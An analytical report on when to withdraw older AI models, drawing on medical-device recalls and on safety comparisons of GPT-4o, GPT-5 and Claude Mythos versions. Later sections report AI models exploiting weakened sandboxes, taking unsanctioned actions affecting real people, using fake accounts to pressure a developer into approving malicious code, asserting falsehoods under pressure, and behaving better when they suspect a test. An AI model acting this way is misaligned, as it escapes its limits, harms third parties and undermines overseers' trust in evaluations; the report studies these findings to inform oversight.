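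On 3 June 2021 Medtronic stopped selling the HVAD and told doctors to stop implanting it. Medtronic (2021) cited the comparisons, the restart failures and "the availability of alternative devices". The FDA recommended using an alternative such as Abbott's HeartMate 3, and that August it classified Medtronic's action as a Class I recall. Because the HVAD had a defect as well as a better rival, the case doesn't show whether a better rival alone would have been enough reason to stop. The decision was also cheap for Medtronic. The HVAD and its accessories had brought in $141 million in the previous financial year, but the company expected its earnings per share to stay the same or rise slightly without them.

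About 4,000 people worldwide were living with an HVAD at the time. Medtronic and the FDA advised against replacing pumps that were working properly, because the surgery would generally be riskier than keeping the pump. They allowed doctors and patients to decide otherwise in individual cases.

*HVAD to Heartmate 3 Device Exchange* (Cogswell, Cantor and colleagues, 2021) checked this advice against a registry of heart-pump patients. It estimated that 73.8% of patients who exchanged an HVAD for a HeartMate 3 were alive six months later, compared with 79.0% of those who kept their HVAD. This is weak evidence that switching does harm. Only 45 patients had made the exchange, all before Medtronic's announcement, and many probably did so because their pump was failing. The paper concluded that an exchange was associated with a significant increase in deaths, and that there was too little evidence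 to support exchanging a pump by choice.

In the same study, among patients who had to have a new pump, 85.9% of those who received a HeartMate 3 were alive a year after the operation, against 66.6% of those who received another HVAD. These figures come from a separate analysis and can't be compared with the six-month estimates. It is usually safer to keep an HVAD while it works, but if it has to be replaced, patients need surgery whichever pump they receive, and the HeartMate 3 is the better choice.

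Medtronic went on supplying batteries, controllers and other external parts. It also offers American patients up to $10,000 towards their own costs if they exchange the pump, even when it doesn't recommend the exchange. It has extended this offer more than once, and the current terms in its *MCS warranty overview* run until 15 December 2026. Medtronic's *HVAD™ performance tracker* (2026) lists 1,023 people still using the pump in January 2026, four and a half years after sales ended. Problems continued to emerge after sales ended, and in April 2022 the FDA warned doctors that a welding defect could make some pumps malfunction.

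The HeartMate 3 couldn't replace the HVAD for every patient. Surgeons had used the HVAD in children weighing as little as 10 kg, but the HeartMate 3 is generally approved only for patients over 30 kg, according to *Fontan Failure*, a review of heart pumps and transplants. Another pump, the Berlin Heart, works in babies of 3 kg, but it sits outside the body, and in most countries patients can't go home with it. Conway, Amdani and colleagues (2023) wrote that removing the HVAD had "created a care gap for younger patients", and that it was unclear whether the HVAD's poorer survival record varied with age. The FDA's letter to doctors made no exception for children, although the agency had kept restricted access to the diabetes drug rosiglitazone for patients whom the alternative might not suit.

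### Guidant's defibrillators

An implanted defibrillator monitors the heart and delivers an electric shock when it detects a dangerous rhythm. In some models made by the American company Guidant, the current could jump back into the device and cause a short circuit, disabling the defibrillator just when the patient needed it.

Guidant discovered in 2002 that one model, the Prizm 2, could fail in this way, and on 13 November it began adding an insulating sleeve to new units. Nobody has reported arcing in units made after that change, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2010). The government later alleged that Guidant kept selling its remaining stock of the old version after the change. Boston Scientific, which bought Guidant in 2006, paid $30 million in 2013 to settle that claim and similar ones about another model, without any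 finding of liability, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Boston Scientific and Subsidiaries to Pay $30 Million*.

That other model, the Renewal, had a similar flaw. In July 2004 Guidant learned that a doctor in Spain had seen a test-screen warning about the wires connecting a patient's Renewal to the heart. The doctor checked the wires, found nothing wrong and sent the patient home. About a week later the patient's heart failed and the Renewal did not work. Guidant stopped shipping the model that August but continued to market units it had already shipped. In March 2005 it sent doctors new instructions for responding to the warning. Guidant knew of twelve arcing incidents in all, but the instructions did not mention the flaw, the death in Spain or any of the other incidents.

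Guidant did not fully disclose the problem to doctors until May 2005, after a New York Times reporter had contacted the company. By then about 24,000 people had the Prizm 2, and Guidant had received 26 reports of failures in the device, including one death, according to FDAnews' *Guidant Notifies Physicians Regarding Implantable Defibrillator*. Guidant issued safety advisories on both models in June, and the FDA classified them as Class I recalls. Patients and their doctors had to decide whether to replace the devices, and the FDA took no position on that choice, according to The New York Times' *Citing Flaws Maker Recalls Heart Devices*.

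Guidant eventually paid just over $296 million in criminal penalties, but not for selling defective defibrillators. It pleaded guilty to two misdemeanours, both concerning what it had told the FDA:

- In August 2003 it reported that the Prizm's performance was "unaffected" by the new sleeve. A company may report minor changes after making them, but it needs approval in advance for a change that affects safety.
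- In March 2005 it failed to notify the FDA of the new instructions for the Renewal, which legally counted as a correction.

Neither charge covered the flaw, the sale of old units or the failure to warn doctors and patients. Judge Donovan Frank noted that the second charge also did not cover what Guidant had left out of its instructions. He found no evidence that the false report or the missing notification had directly harmed anyone, so he ordered no compensation for patients. But he rejected the first plea deal, partly because it included no probation. In January 2011 he sentenced Guidant to a fine of $253,962,251, forfeiture of $42,079,675 and three years' probation, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Medical Device Manufacturer Guidant Sentenced for Failure to Report Defibrillator Safety Problems*.

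Guidant's crimes were describing a safety fix to the regulator as a minor change and failing to tell the regulator about a later correction. The criminal case therefore didn't establish that a company must stop selling an old version of a product once it has fixed its flaw in a new one. Whether a company must compensate people injured by old stock is a separate question of civil law.

### The ban on powdered gloves

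Manufacturers used to put powder on medical gloves to make them easier to pull on. The powder could carry proteins from latex gloves into the air and cause allergic reactions, including asthma. If it got inside the body during surgery, it could inflame tissue or make organs stick together. The FDA banned powdered gloves in December 2016, its first ban on a device in 33 years, according to AORN's *In Rare Move, FDA Bans Powdered Gloves*.

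The FDA's final rule *Banned Devices; Powdered Surgeon's Gloves, Powdered Patient Examination Gloves, and Absorbable Powder* (2016) weighed the risks of powdered gloves against the benefits of keeping them on sale. It took into account that powder-free gloves were readily available, gave the same protection and had none of the powder's risks. The powder's remaining advantages were comfort and ease of use, which the FDA called "nominal" compared with the harm.

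Some users disagreed, telling the FDA that powder-free gloves were hard to put on, particularly with sweaty hands. The agency cited a study that found some powder-free gloves went on easily over wet hands. It accepted that some people might lose a little comfort, but pointed out that powdered gloves had fallen to 7% of sales in 2010 and, by one projection, to 2% in 2015. These sales figures are better evidence than the 0.1% of users who chose GPT-4o, because glove buyers could choose either kind. Even so, a small share shows only that few people will lose something, and each of them could still lose a lot.

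Other critics asked for a warning label instead. The FDA replied that a label would not stop the powder from spreading, and that many of the people at risk would never see one. Patients often don't know what gloves their doctor is wearing, and others in the room can breathe in the powder. The agency kept powder-free latex gloves on the market with an allergy warning, because those gloves mainly endanger the wearer and the people the wearer touches.

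The FDA's ban took effect after 30 days and covered gloves that hospitals had already bought. Companies had asked for between 90 days and 18 months to use up stock, but the agency refused because a delay would have prolonged a risk it had just found unreasonable.

### New users and existing users

The HVAD case suggests deciding separately for new and existing users. New patients had nothing to gain from the riskier pump if the HeartMate 3 suited them, whereas existing patients would have needed another operation to switch. The FDA made no such distinction for gloves, since hospitals could discard them without hurting anyone. Existing users therefore need separate treatment when giving up the product would harm them, not simply because they already use it.

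An AI developer can apply the same distinction by closing a legacy model to new users while letting existing users keep access for a time. In August 2025, OpenAI instead restored GPT-4o to paying subscribers, whether or not they had relied on it before.

But existing users may also be the people most at risk. For example, continued access may harm someone whose delusion the model has encouraged for months. A developer would need to find out how keeping access and losing it each affect such people before letting every existing user keep the model.

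### Disclosing a known fix

Doctors choosing a defibrillator in 2003 needed to know that Guidant had fixed a potentially fatal flaw in newer units. They could then have checked the manufacturing date and implanted a safer unit at no extra risk to the patient.

Guidant defended its silence as medically appropriate, arguing that disclosure could also do harm. Some evidence supports this. *Complications associated with implantable cardioverter-defibrillator replacement in response to device advisories* (2006) surveyed 17 Canadian hospitals about patients whose defibrillators doctors had replaced after recalls. Of 533 patients, 5.8% had major complications and two died. *Managing patients with advisory defibrillator leads* reports that this was more harm than the malfunctions had caused. But these patients already had a device and needed careful advice about whether to replace it. The danger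 of replacement did not justify failing to tell doctors about the flaw when they were choosing a patient's first device.

The FDA's distinction between reducing a health risk and merely improving a product is useful for AI models. Almost every successor is better in some way, and treating each improvement as an admission of danger would make warnings meaningless. But if a developer trains a successor to stop encouraging delusions because the older model did so, the developer should tell users of the older model the reason. Advertising the change only as a better personality would hide the reason from them, much as Guidant hid the purpose of the sleeve in its report.

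People can use a detailed account of how to get dangerous instructions out of an older AI model. Disclosure didn't carry this risk for defibrillators, because nobody can exploit a short circuit by reading about it. An AI developer can disclose that the weakness exists without publishing the method.

### Supporting the people who remain

Patients with an HVAD heart pump still needed parts, medical advice and warnings about new faults after sales ended in June 2021. Stopping all support then would have made the pump more dangerous for them. Comparable support for a legacy model would mean continuing to monitor it for harm, maintaining its safeguards and helping people move to the successor when they are ready.

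Support is easier to justify when the number of users is falling. With no new implants, the number of people using an HVAD fell by about three-quarters in under five years, as patients died, received transplants or had their pumps removed. A legacy model that stays open to new users may not lose users in the same way, and good support could encourage people to stay. The developer could avoid this by supporting the model only until a set shutdown date, which Medtronic could not do for a pump that was keeping someone alive.

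### Where the comparison with a hosted model breaks down

The advice to keep a working HVAD depended on the danger of surgery, and ending access to a hosted model requires no comparably dangerous procedure. Losing a model may still hurt some people badly, but the developer needs evidence of that from its own users.

A hosted model also differs from an implant because its developer must run it again for every request. An HVAD already in a patient's chest keeps pumping without a new decision by Medtronic, although the patient needs replacement parts. In this respect, a hosted model is more like a glove taken fresh from the box, and a developer that keeps a legacy model available is still supplying it.

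Correcting a hosted model is also easier than correcting an implant. A developer can retrain a model or filter its replies for everyone at once, whereas Guidant could not add a sleeve to a defibrillator already in someone's chest. But users may be attached to the behaviour the developer wants to correct, and API customers choose model snapshots because those versions don't change.

A model like gpt-oss-120b is the closest match to an implant, because OpenAI can't take back its published weights. If OpenAI found a serious fault, it could still stop distributing the model, warn users and offer a corrected version.

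## Checking whether the successor is safer, and for whom

An AI successor is less well understood than fexofenadine was. It may behave differently from its predecessor in unexpected ways, even if the two share a name, so the developer has to test both models on the same tasks. The developer also has to find out what people will use once the older model is gone, because some won't switch to the successor.

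### Safer in what respect

A language model can harm people in several largely unrelated ways. It can miss signs that a user is suicidal, or encourage a delusion. It can show a criminal how to break into a hospital's computers. If it works as an agent, carrying out long tasks on a computer with little supervision, it can take actions that nobody authorised. Training against one of these failures may not reduce the others, and it can make another worse. For example, a model that engages more fully with a distressed person has more chances to give that person bad advice.

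Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has reported that two recent successors did worse than earlier models on some measure. According to its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5, the risk that the model will act against its developer's intentions is very low, but higher than for previous Sonnet models. Anthropic also found that Mythos 5.1, which followed Mythos 5 in September 2026, was less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models. It more often followed instructions to assert things it knew to be false. Neither result justifies keeping everyone on the older version, but a developer that assumed every release was safer would have missed both.

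A newer model can also be riskier because it is more capable. When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, it worried that people could use the model for serious cyberattacks, so it had an older and weaker model, Opus 4.8, answer some questions instead (Anthropic, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, 2026). Fable 5.2, released in November, still sends blocked cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8 and blocked biology requests to Opus 5 (Pogorelec, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, 2026). Anthropic considers the older model safer for answering questions about how to exploit a software flaw, but that isn't evidence of which model would treat a grieving user better.

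### Three OpenAI models in scripted conversations

The most detailed independent comparison of GPT-4o with newer models concerns emotional conversations. In *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, Keeman and Keeman (2026) tested the complaint that GPT-4o's replacements had lost its warmth. They compared GPT-4o with o4-mini and GPT-5-mini, a smaller model in the GPT-5 family.

A clinical psychologist designed 14 ten-turn conversations with the user's messages fixed in advance. Eight dealt with mental health, including grief, panic attacks and suicidal thoughts. In the other six, the user treated the AI as a companion. In each conversation, the user disclosed a problem, then pressed for advice, grew attached to the AI, and brought up a new source of stress before the conversation resolved.

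Because a model's replies vary, Keeman and Keeman ran every conversation five times with each model, which produced 210 conversations and 2,100 replies. Another language model then scored each reply from 1 to 10 on six dimensions, considering the conversation up to that point.

| Dimension and its weight in the overall score | GPT-4o | o4-mini | GPT-5-mini | Significant difference? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
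| Crisis detection (30%) | 8.41 | 8.93 | 9.20 | Yes |
| Advice safety (20%) | 9.70 | 9.39 | 9.28 | Yes |
| Empathy (15%) | 8.73 | 8.80 | 8.83 | No |
| Reliability (15%) | 8.93 | 8.77 | 8.67 | Yes |
| Consistency (10%) | 9.70 | 9.66 | 9.66 | No |
| Boundaries with the user (10%) | 9.91 | 9.83 | 9.89 | No |
| Overall | 9.07 | 9.14 | 9.20 | No |

GPT-5-mini was better at crisis detection, which means recognising that someone is in danger and responding appropriately, for instance by pointing them to emergency help. It was worse at advice safety, which means avoiding harmful advice and leaving medical questions to professionals. It was also slightly worse on reliability, which covers factual accuracy and suitable referrals.

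The overall score is a poor guide to which model is safer, because it depends on how much weight each dimension gets. Keeman and Keeman gave crisis detection 30% and advice safety 20%, because they reasonably judged missing a crisis to be the worst mistake. If they had swapped these two weights, GPT-4o and GPT-5-mini would both have scored 9.20.

A model's average score can also obscure its worst responses. In one conversation, a 17-year-old with a history of self-harm was in acute distress. GPT-4o's crisis detection score fell to 3.6 in the second and third turns, and it failed to recognise the crisis in two of the five runs. GPT-5-mini's score never fell below 7.8. Because GPT-4o recovered once the user had made the crisis explicit, its average for the whole conversation was 6.76, which looks mediocre rather than dangerous.

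Something similar happened with a lonely retiree who was becoming dependent on the AI. GPT-4o's score for crisis detection started out perfect, since there was no crisis yet, but fell to 4.0 by the eighth turn as signs of distress accumulated. GPT-5-mini's score stayed at about 9.9.

The older model, GPT-4o, did better in other conversations. With a user who had panic attacks, it scored 9.68 for advice safety and GPT-5-mini scored 7.64. In another conversation, the user used guilt to try to extract unsafe medical advice. Every model gave way at the second turn, but GPT-4o averaged 7.58, GPT-5-mini 6.46 and o4-mini 5.84. The o4-mini model scored between 3 and 4 for five turns in a row.

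GPT-4o's scores also varied the most of the three models at spotting crises (a standard deviation of 2.26, against 1.03 for GPT-5-mini) and the least at avoiding unsafe advice (1.05, against 1.56). Keeman and Keeman argue that a model that always scores 8 is better for vulnerable people than one that averages 8 but sometimes scores 0. This seems right for crisis detection, where a single failure can be fatal.

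If these results hold, GPT-5-mini is probably the safer model for someone in danger, since failing to notice a suicidal teenager is usually worse than saying too much about panic attacks. GPT-4o may be safer for someone who isn't in crisis but wants a chatbot's opinion on their medication.

There are reasons to treat the scores cautiously, though. Keeman and Keeman used EmpathyC, a scoring platform that belongs to Michael Keeman's company, Keido Labs. They disclose this, and they took no money from OpenAI or any other model developer. But no human clinicians checked the scores. Language models that judge other models can respond to style rather than substance. Keeman and Keeman cite research in which apologetic wording changed such judges' safety preferences by up to 98%. If the judge gave GPT-5-mini higher scores for how it phrases concern, the successor would appear safer than it is.

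Fixed scripts make the comparison fair but less realistic. A real teenager whose first hint goes unnoticed might stop hinting, or might say something much plainer, but in the test the next line was the same whatever the model replied. With five runs per conversation, a couple of bad ones can also change a model's score a lot.

Keeman and Keeman may not have tested the models that ChatGPT users had. They reached GPT-4o through the API and gave no snapshot date in their list of models, so their version may not have been the chat-tuned one that people grew attached to. They also used GPT-5-mini as the successor, while the subscribers who lost GPT-4o in February 2026 were moving to GPT-5.2. Their finding that empathy didn't change is therefore weaker evidence against those users' complaints than the paper's title suggests.

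### OpenAI's own figures

In October 2025, OpenAI published a comparison of an updated GPT-5 with GPT-4o. Experts found 39% fewer undesired responses from the updated GPT-5 in challenging mental health conversations, such as those with signs of psychosis or mania, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations*. Neowin's *OpenAI says GPT-5 can recognize and respond to mental health crises* reports reductions of 52% for suicide and self-harm and 42% for emotional reliance on the chatbot.

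These results agree with Keeman and Keeman's on crisis detection, and they rely on human experts rather than a language model. But OpenAI decided what counted as a desired response and had an interest in showing improvement. It's also hard to judge the size of the benefit from percentage reductions alone. A 52% cut could mean going from 40 bad replies in every 100 to about 19, or from 4 to about 2.

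Separate figures show how much the answer depends on the date. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* gives automated test scores for the August and October 2025 versions of GPT-5. Higher scores are better, and 1 is perfect.

| Test category | GPT-5, August 2025 | GPT-5, October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Mental health | 0.273 | 0.926 |
| Emotional reliance | 0.507 | 0.976 |
| Self-harm, where the user expresses intent | 0.874 | 0.933 |
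| Extremism | 0.933 | 0.925 |

Neowin reports the jump in the mental health score straight after the comparison with GPT-4o, which could lead readers to think GPT-4o was the starting point. Windows Central's *OpenAI's staggering mental health crisis revealed* correctly identifies the starting point as the earlier GPT-5.

When OpenAI first removed GPT-4o, in August 2025, it therefore moved people to a successor that gave mostly unsatisfactory replies on OpenAI's hardest mental health tests. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most*, published after the launch of GPT-5, lists emotional reliance, mental health emergencies and sycophancy as areas where the company was still working on improvements. GPT-4o might have scored even lower on the same tests. But the October results can't justify the August removal, because the model that produced them didn't exist yet.

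Difficult tests also exaggerate how much users gain. In the mental health tests, unsatisfactory replies fell by about 90% between August and October. OpenAI estimated that they fell by 65% in real mental health conversations. A developer weighing harms should use the 65% estimate.

In its system card for GPT-5.1, OpenAI explains why the two kinds of measurement differ. The tests focus on conversations close to the worst case, which are typically very long and contain bad replies from past models in the earlier turns. This is a sensible way to check that a new model recovers from old mistakes, but it may favour the successor. Tests designed around an older model's failures can easily leave out situations that the older model handled well and its successor doesn't.

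Live measurements have a different weakness, which is imprecision. Serious failures are rare, and OpenAI often compares versions by giving each to a fairly small group of users, so it warns that the results have wide error bars. A rare problem can still affect many people. OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of users active in a given week show possible signs of a psychosis or mania emergency, which would be about 560,000 people if ChatGPT has 800 million weekly users.

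Comparing people who choose the older model with everyone else can also mislead a developer. By early 2026, the subscribers still selecting GPT-4o were a small and unusual group, and many had strong feelings about it. If they were in crisis more often than other users, the model might be the cause, or lonely people might have been more likely to choose it. Randomly assigning similar people to the two models would help separate these explanations, but the developer would have to include people who had used the older model for months. Frail patients who were stable on warfarin responded to switching differently from patients starting treatment, and people with long conversation histories might likewise respond differently from new users.

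### Mythos 5 and its successor

Anthropic has reported a much larger gap between versions of Mythos, a line of models it offers to approved organisations, mainly for cybersecurity and biomedical research. For the test, it deliberately weakened a sandbox, a closed-off computing environment meant to stop a program from affecting anything outside it, and recorded whether the model exploited the weakness. Mythos 5 used outside credentials or files in 39% of scenarios, compared with 3.1% for Mythos 5.2 and 3.3% for Opus 5.5, another recent Claude model, according to Pogorelec.

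Mythos 5 had already caused trouble in a test outside Anthropic, run by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body. AISI had asked it to hack into a simulated network and retrieve a protected piece of data. AISI had left internet access on, as it normally did at the time, and Anthropic's cybersecurity safeguards were off. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that in one of these runs, the model used fake accounts to pressure a real software developer into approving malicious code.

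Anthropic did not withdraw Mythos 5 after AISI published its report on 4 August 2026, and later that month made it available to more security teams. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* presents this as a way to strengthen cyber defence. *Anthropic Expands Mythos 5 for Security Audits* (Mboizi, 2026) reports that the wider offer was for scanning code for vulnerabilities, with safeguards and mandatory human review. This was more controlled than AISI's exercise, so the decision wasn't necessarily reckless. Anthropic also had no clearly better Mythos model to offer yet. An outside partner testing Mythos 5.1 saw it exploit a flaw in its sandbox to read files it shouldn't have reached, although Anthropic rated the incident low in severity.

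Mythos 5.2 changed the comparison when it arrived on 9 November. It is unclear whether Anthropic has kept Mythos 5 available since then. The case for withdrawing Mythos 5 looks strong, and closer to the FDA's case against terfenadine than to anything in the history of GPT-4o. Mythos 5.2 is better at finding software flaws and costs less. Anthropic charged $10 per million tokens (small chunks of text) that a customer sent to Mythos 5, and $50 per million that the model produced. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists prices of $8 and $40 for Mythos 5.2. Anthropic also knows who its Mythos customers are, so it could ask each of them whether they still need the older model for anything.

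The 39% figure comes from a test that Anthropic built to give Mythos 5 an opportunity to break the rules, so it doesn't measure how often the model breaks them in customers' tasks. A customer with a secure sandbox and a person checking the output gives it far fewer opportunities. The figure is still useful for comparing models, provided that they all approached the test in the same way.

### Models that recognise tests

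There is a good chance that a successor's safety tests don't show how it behaves in ordinary use. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as its developer intends. If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, its score will overstate how well it behaves in ordinary use.

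This problem is known as evaluation awareness. Anthropic and AISI both examined why newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 had in AISI's exercise. According to XenoSpectrum, they disagreed over whether the reason was improved training or the newer models' awareness of being tested.

In the extreme case, Mythos 5.2 could be no safer than Mythos 5 in real use. Suppose it behaved perfectly whenever it suspected a test, and exactly like Mythos 5 the rest of the time. It would have to suspect a test in about 92% of scenarios to bring the sandbox figure down from 39% to 3.1%. AISI's finding of 96% is high enough to make this possible.

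That extreme case is unlikely, because a model can consider that it might be in a test without changing what it does. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes a narrower measure that Anthropic has. An investigator uses tools that read a model's internal activity, and a judge then scores each test conversation from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means awareness of the test was connected to a specific choice the model made. Mythos 5.2 reached that level in 43% of conversations, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

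If Mythos 5.2 had behaved perfectly in only 43% of the sandbox scenarios and like Mythos 5 in the others, its figure would have been about 22%, far above the 3.1% that Anthropic recorded. Opus 5.5's awareness affected its choices less often, yet it did almost as well in the sandbox test. These numbers come from different tests and can't be combined precisely, but they suggest that training made a real difference. The size of that difference is much less certain than the drop from 39% to 3.1% implies.

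cheema complains that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how awareness changes Mythos 5.2's behaviour, or even in which direction. Anthropic could get some idea by running the same task in versions that look more and less like a test. Making a convincing version takes work, because inconsistent data or unrealistic responses from the software can reveal to a model that a situation is artificial, as AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026) points out.

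The same article's main point is that OpenAI sees the problem growing in its newer models. If each generation recognises tests more often, and recognising a test improves behaviour, the comparisons used to decide whether to withdraw an older model will tend to favour its successor, and repeating the same kind of test would not remove that bias. Developers can partly compensate by monitoring models in real use, but this is also becoming harder. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, found that many of the properties that let people monitor AI agents are weakening, some faster than expected.

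A developer can still act on a large gap like the one between Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.2, especially when customers can switch easily. A gap of a few percentage points on a test that both models may have recognised is a weak reason to withdraw a model that people depend on.

### The same model in an app and through an API

A user's safety depends on the model and on the filters, instructions and monitoring that developers add to it, which can differ between products. A model's safety baseline is how it behaves without these protections. Test results for the baseline may therefore be a poor guide to the safety of a particular product, and vice versa.

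Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable blocks high-risk cybersecurity work and most biology research. Comparing Mythos 5 with Fable 5.2 would therefore mix the effects of better training with those of stricter blocking. If most of the benefit came from the blocking, Anthropic could add the same blocking to the older model instead of withdrawing it.

ChatGPT also adds protections that its underlying models lack. In 2026, OpenAI tested giving a model summaries of relevant safety context in sensitive conversations. With GPT-5.5 Instant, then ChatGPT's default, this improved safe responses by 39% in suicide and self-harm cases and by 52% in cases where someone might harm others. Another company that uses the same model through the API wouldn't get this benefit unless it built something similar.

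After OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, someone who missed the model could look for another company's companion app that still ran on it through the API. They would be using an older snapshot of the model, perhaps with weaker protections than ChatGPT's. If people did this, the removal could have left some of them less safe.

API access isn't always the riskier kind, however. A business that uses GPT-4o to sort invoices doesn't expose anyone to its flattery, and a shop's chatbot may be instructed to discuss only orders and refunds. If a model may encourage delusions, a developer could first withdraw it from companion apps, where conversations are long and personal, and let invoice software keep using it for longer. To do that, the developer needs to know what its API customers use the model for.

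### Rival services and open-weight models

A patient who stopped taking terfenadine could switch only to other drugs that the FDA had approved. Chatbots need no comparable approval, so a former GPT-4o user may switch to one that is much worse than the model the developer withdrew.

It's difficult to say how much worse. OpenAI's 52% reduction in bad replies about self-harm and Anthropic's 3.1% rate in the sandbox test come from different tests with different definitions of failure, so they can't show which company's models are safer. Keeman and Keeman tested only OpenAI's models, though they suggest extending the comparison to other companies. Their method would suit this, because every model would respond to the same user with the same problem, and the same judge would score the replies. A fair comparison would also have to test each service as its customers use it, with its own instructions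 and filters in place.

For people who valued GPT-4o mainly as company, the most important alternatives may be companion apps, and the evidence about some of these is worrying. In their review of earlier research, Keeman and Keeman describe a 2025 study which found that companion chatbots on several platforms routinely ignored users who clearly refused sexual or harassing content. They also note that Character.AI, a popular companion service, barred users under 18 in October 2025 after lawsuits linking its chatbots to teenage suicides. Unlike an adult, a 17-year-old leaving GPT-4o would then have had to look elsewhere, possibly to a service with fewer rules.

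Some users of a withdrawn model will turn to open-weight models, which anyone can download. Users can retrain these models to remove refusals or run them without filters, and nobody monitors a conversation on a person's own computer for signs of a crisis. An open-weight model may still be safe for many purposes, but the developer that withdrew the hosted model can no longer protect the users who switch to one, or find out how they are doing.

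### How many users have to move to the successor

Whether withdrawal reduces harm depends on how risky each alternative is and how many people choose it. The following example is invented, as are all the numbers in the rest of this calculation. Suppose that in a year, an older model causes 10 serious harms per million users, its successor causes 4, and a rival service causes 20. The developer withdraws the older model. A share *s* of its users move to the successor, and everyone else goes to the rival. The number of harms per million users is then:

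4*s* + 20(1 − *s*) = 20 − 16*s*

This is less than 10 only if *s* is greater than 10/16, or 62.5%. If fewer than 62.5% of users move to the successor, withdrawing the more dangerous of the developer's two models increases the total harm.

For withdrawal not to increase harm, the share of users who have to move to the successor is the rival's harm rate minus the older model's, divided by the rival's rate minus the successor's. If the rival causes 12 harms instead of 20, only 25% of users have to move. If it causes fewer than 10, withdrawal reduces harm whichever of the two models users choose. If the successor's true rate is 8 instead of 4, perhaps because it behaved better in tests than it does in real use, the threshold rises from 62.5% to about 83%.

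Withdrawing a model may also hurt people, such as someone who loses what they regard as their main source of support. If withdrawal causes 2 additional harms per million users, 75% of users have to move to the successor for withdrawal to reduce harm within the year. If it causes 6, it can't reduce harm within the year even if everybody moves.

Harm from the change happens mostly once, while the benefit of a safer model continues, so counting over a longer period usually favours withdrawal. But the developer should count only the time it would otherwise have kept the older model. If it already planned to retire the model in six months for commercial reasons, withdrawing it today prevents at most 3 harms per million users rather than 6.

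Some people will stop using chatbots altogether. If half the users move to the successor, a quarter go to the rival and a quarter stop, there are 7 harms per million, so withdrawal reduces harm even though fewer than 62.5% of users moved to the successor. This assumes that people who stop suffer no harm, which would be wrong for anyone the older model was helping to cope.

The average share can also mislead, because the people most at risk may be the least willing to switch. Suppose 100,000 of the million users are especially vulnerable and suffer 8 of the 10 harms. Assume also that the successor cuts the risk by 60% and the rival doubles it, both for vulnerable users and for everyone else, which matches the original rates of 4 and 20.

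| | Other users | Vulnerable users | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 900,000 | 100,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Harms with the older model | 2 | 8 | 10 |
| Share who move to the successor | 90% | 40% | 85% |
| Harms after withdrawal | 1.1 | 10.9 | 12 |

In this case 85% of users move to the successor, well above the threshold, but serious harm still rises by a fifth. The developer would have to persuade more of the vulnerable group to move before withdrawal made sense. Helping a few thousand of them move could do more good than raising the overall share by moving users who were never in much danger.

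Companies could easily misuse this kind of calculation. Almost any developer can point to a worse competitor and claim that its users would switch to it, and if every developer did so, none would withdraw anything. The claim deserves weight only when the developer has evidence of where people actually go and how risky the alternative is. Without that evidence, the successor's lower risk is a better basis for deciding whether to withdraw the older model.

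Developers can collect some of this evidence. OpenAI had a chance to in August 2025, when it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT and then restored it. Its records could show how many regular GPT-4o users moved to GPT-5, how many used ChatGPT less, and how many cancelled their subscriptions. The records couldn't show where the people who left had gone, but OpenAI could have asked them. A developer that withdraws a model in stages can collect the same evidence from the first group to lose access, and change its plans before the other users lose access too.

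## What users attached to an older model lose

When OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, some users complained about losing a work tool and others mourned it as a friend. Many of them protested on X under the hashtag #keep4o, and a smaller group was still campaigning in October 2026. Researchers have since analysed tens of thousands of these posts. Others have studied what happened when companion apps, which offer chatbots as friends or partners, changed or shut down. Developers can use this research to estimate what users would lose if a model were withdrawn, though nearly all of it relies on what people chose to write in public.

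### What the protesters wrote

For *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, Lai (2026) collected 1,482 English posts with the hashtag from 6 to 14 August 2025. Two researchers read them all and applied ten codes. About 27% of the posts expressed relational attachment, meaning the writer treated GPT-4o as a friend or companion. About 13% expressed what Lai calls instrumental dependency, and 6.3% expressed both. Most posts (59%) fitted none of the codes.

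Most of the 13% of posts counted as "instrumental dependency" were coded for feeling valued, confident and understood (9.6% of all posts) rather than for productivity (3.7%), although the label suggests needing the model for work. One person wrote that losing GPT-4o without notice was a huge blow to a creative business, but complaints like that were rare. The 27% figure for attachment may also be too low, because it can't include all of the 33% of posts that were coded separately as treating GPT-4o as more than a tool.

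Lai also looked at posts that mentioned losing the choice of model. Of these, 27.7% used the language of rights, such as consent or having a say, compared with 14.9% of the other posts. Grief and betrayal were not clearly more common in them. Lai concludes that taking away the choice turned private complaints into a collective protest. That's plausible, but writing about being forced to switch already involves language close to that of rights, so the link may partly reflect vocabulary.

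A much larger and longer study of the protest, Wu's *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026), collected 61,846 original posts in 38 languages from August 2025 to March 2026. Wu used GPT-4o mini, a smaller version of the disputed model, to code the 57,419 posts that were clear enough to interpret. The most common main themes were OpenAI's response and whether users could trust the company (15.3%), people's experiences with GPT-4o (14.9%), the campaign itself (10.9%), user rights and AI governance (9.7%), the model's distinctive qualities (9.5%), OpenAI's changes to its behaviour (7.9%) and the handling of the transition (6.7%). Only 2.3% of posts were mainly about alternatives, and 22.8% had no clear theme.

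About 40% of the posts gave a reason for keeping the model or opposing the changes. A post could count towards two reasons.

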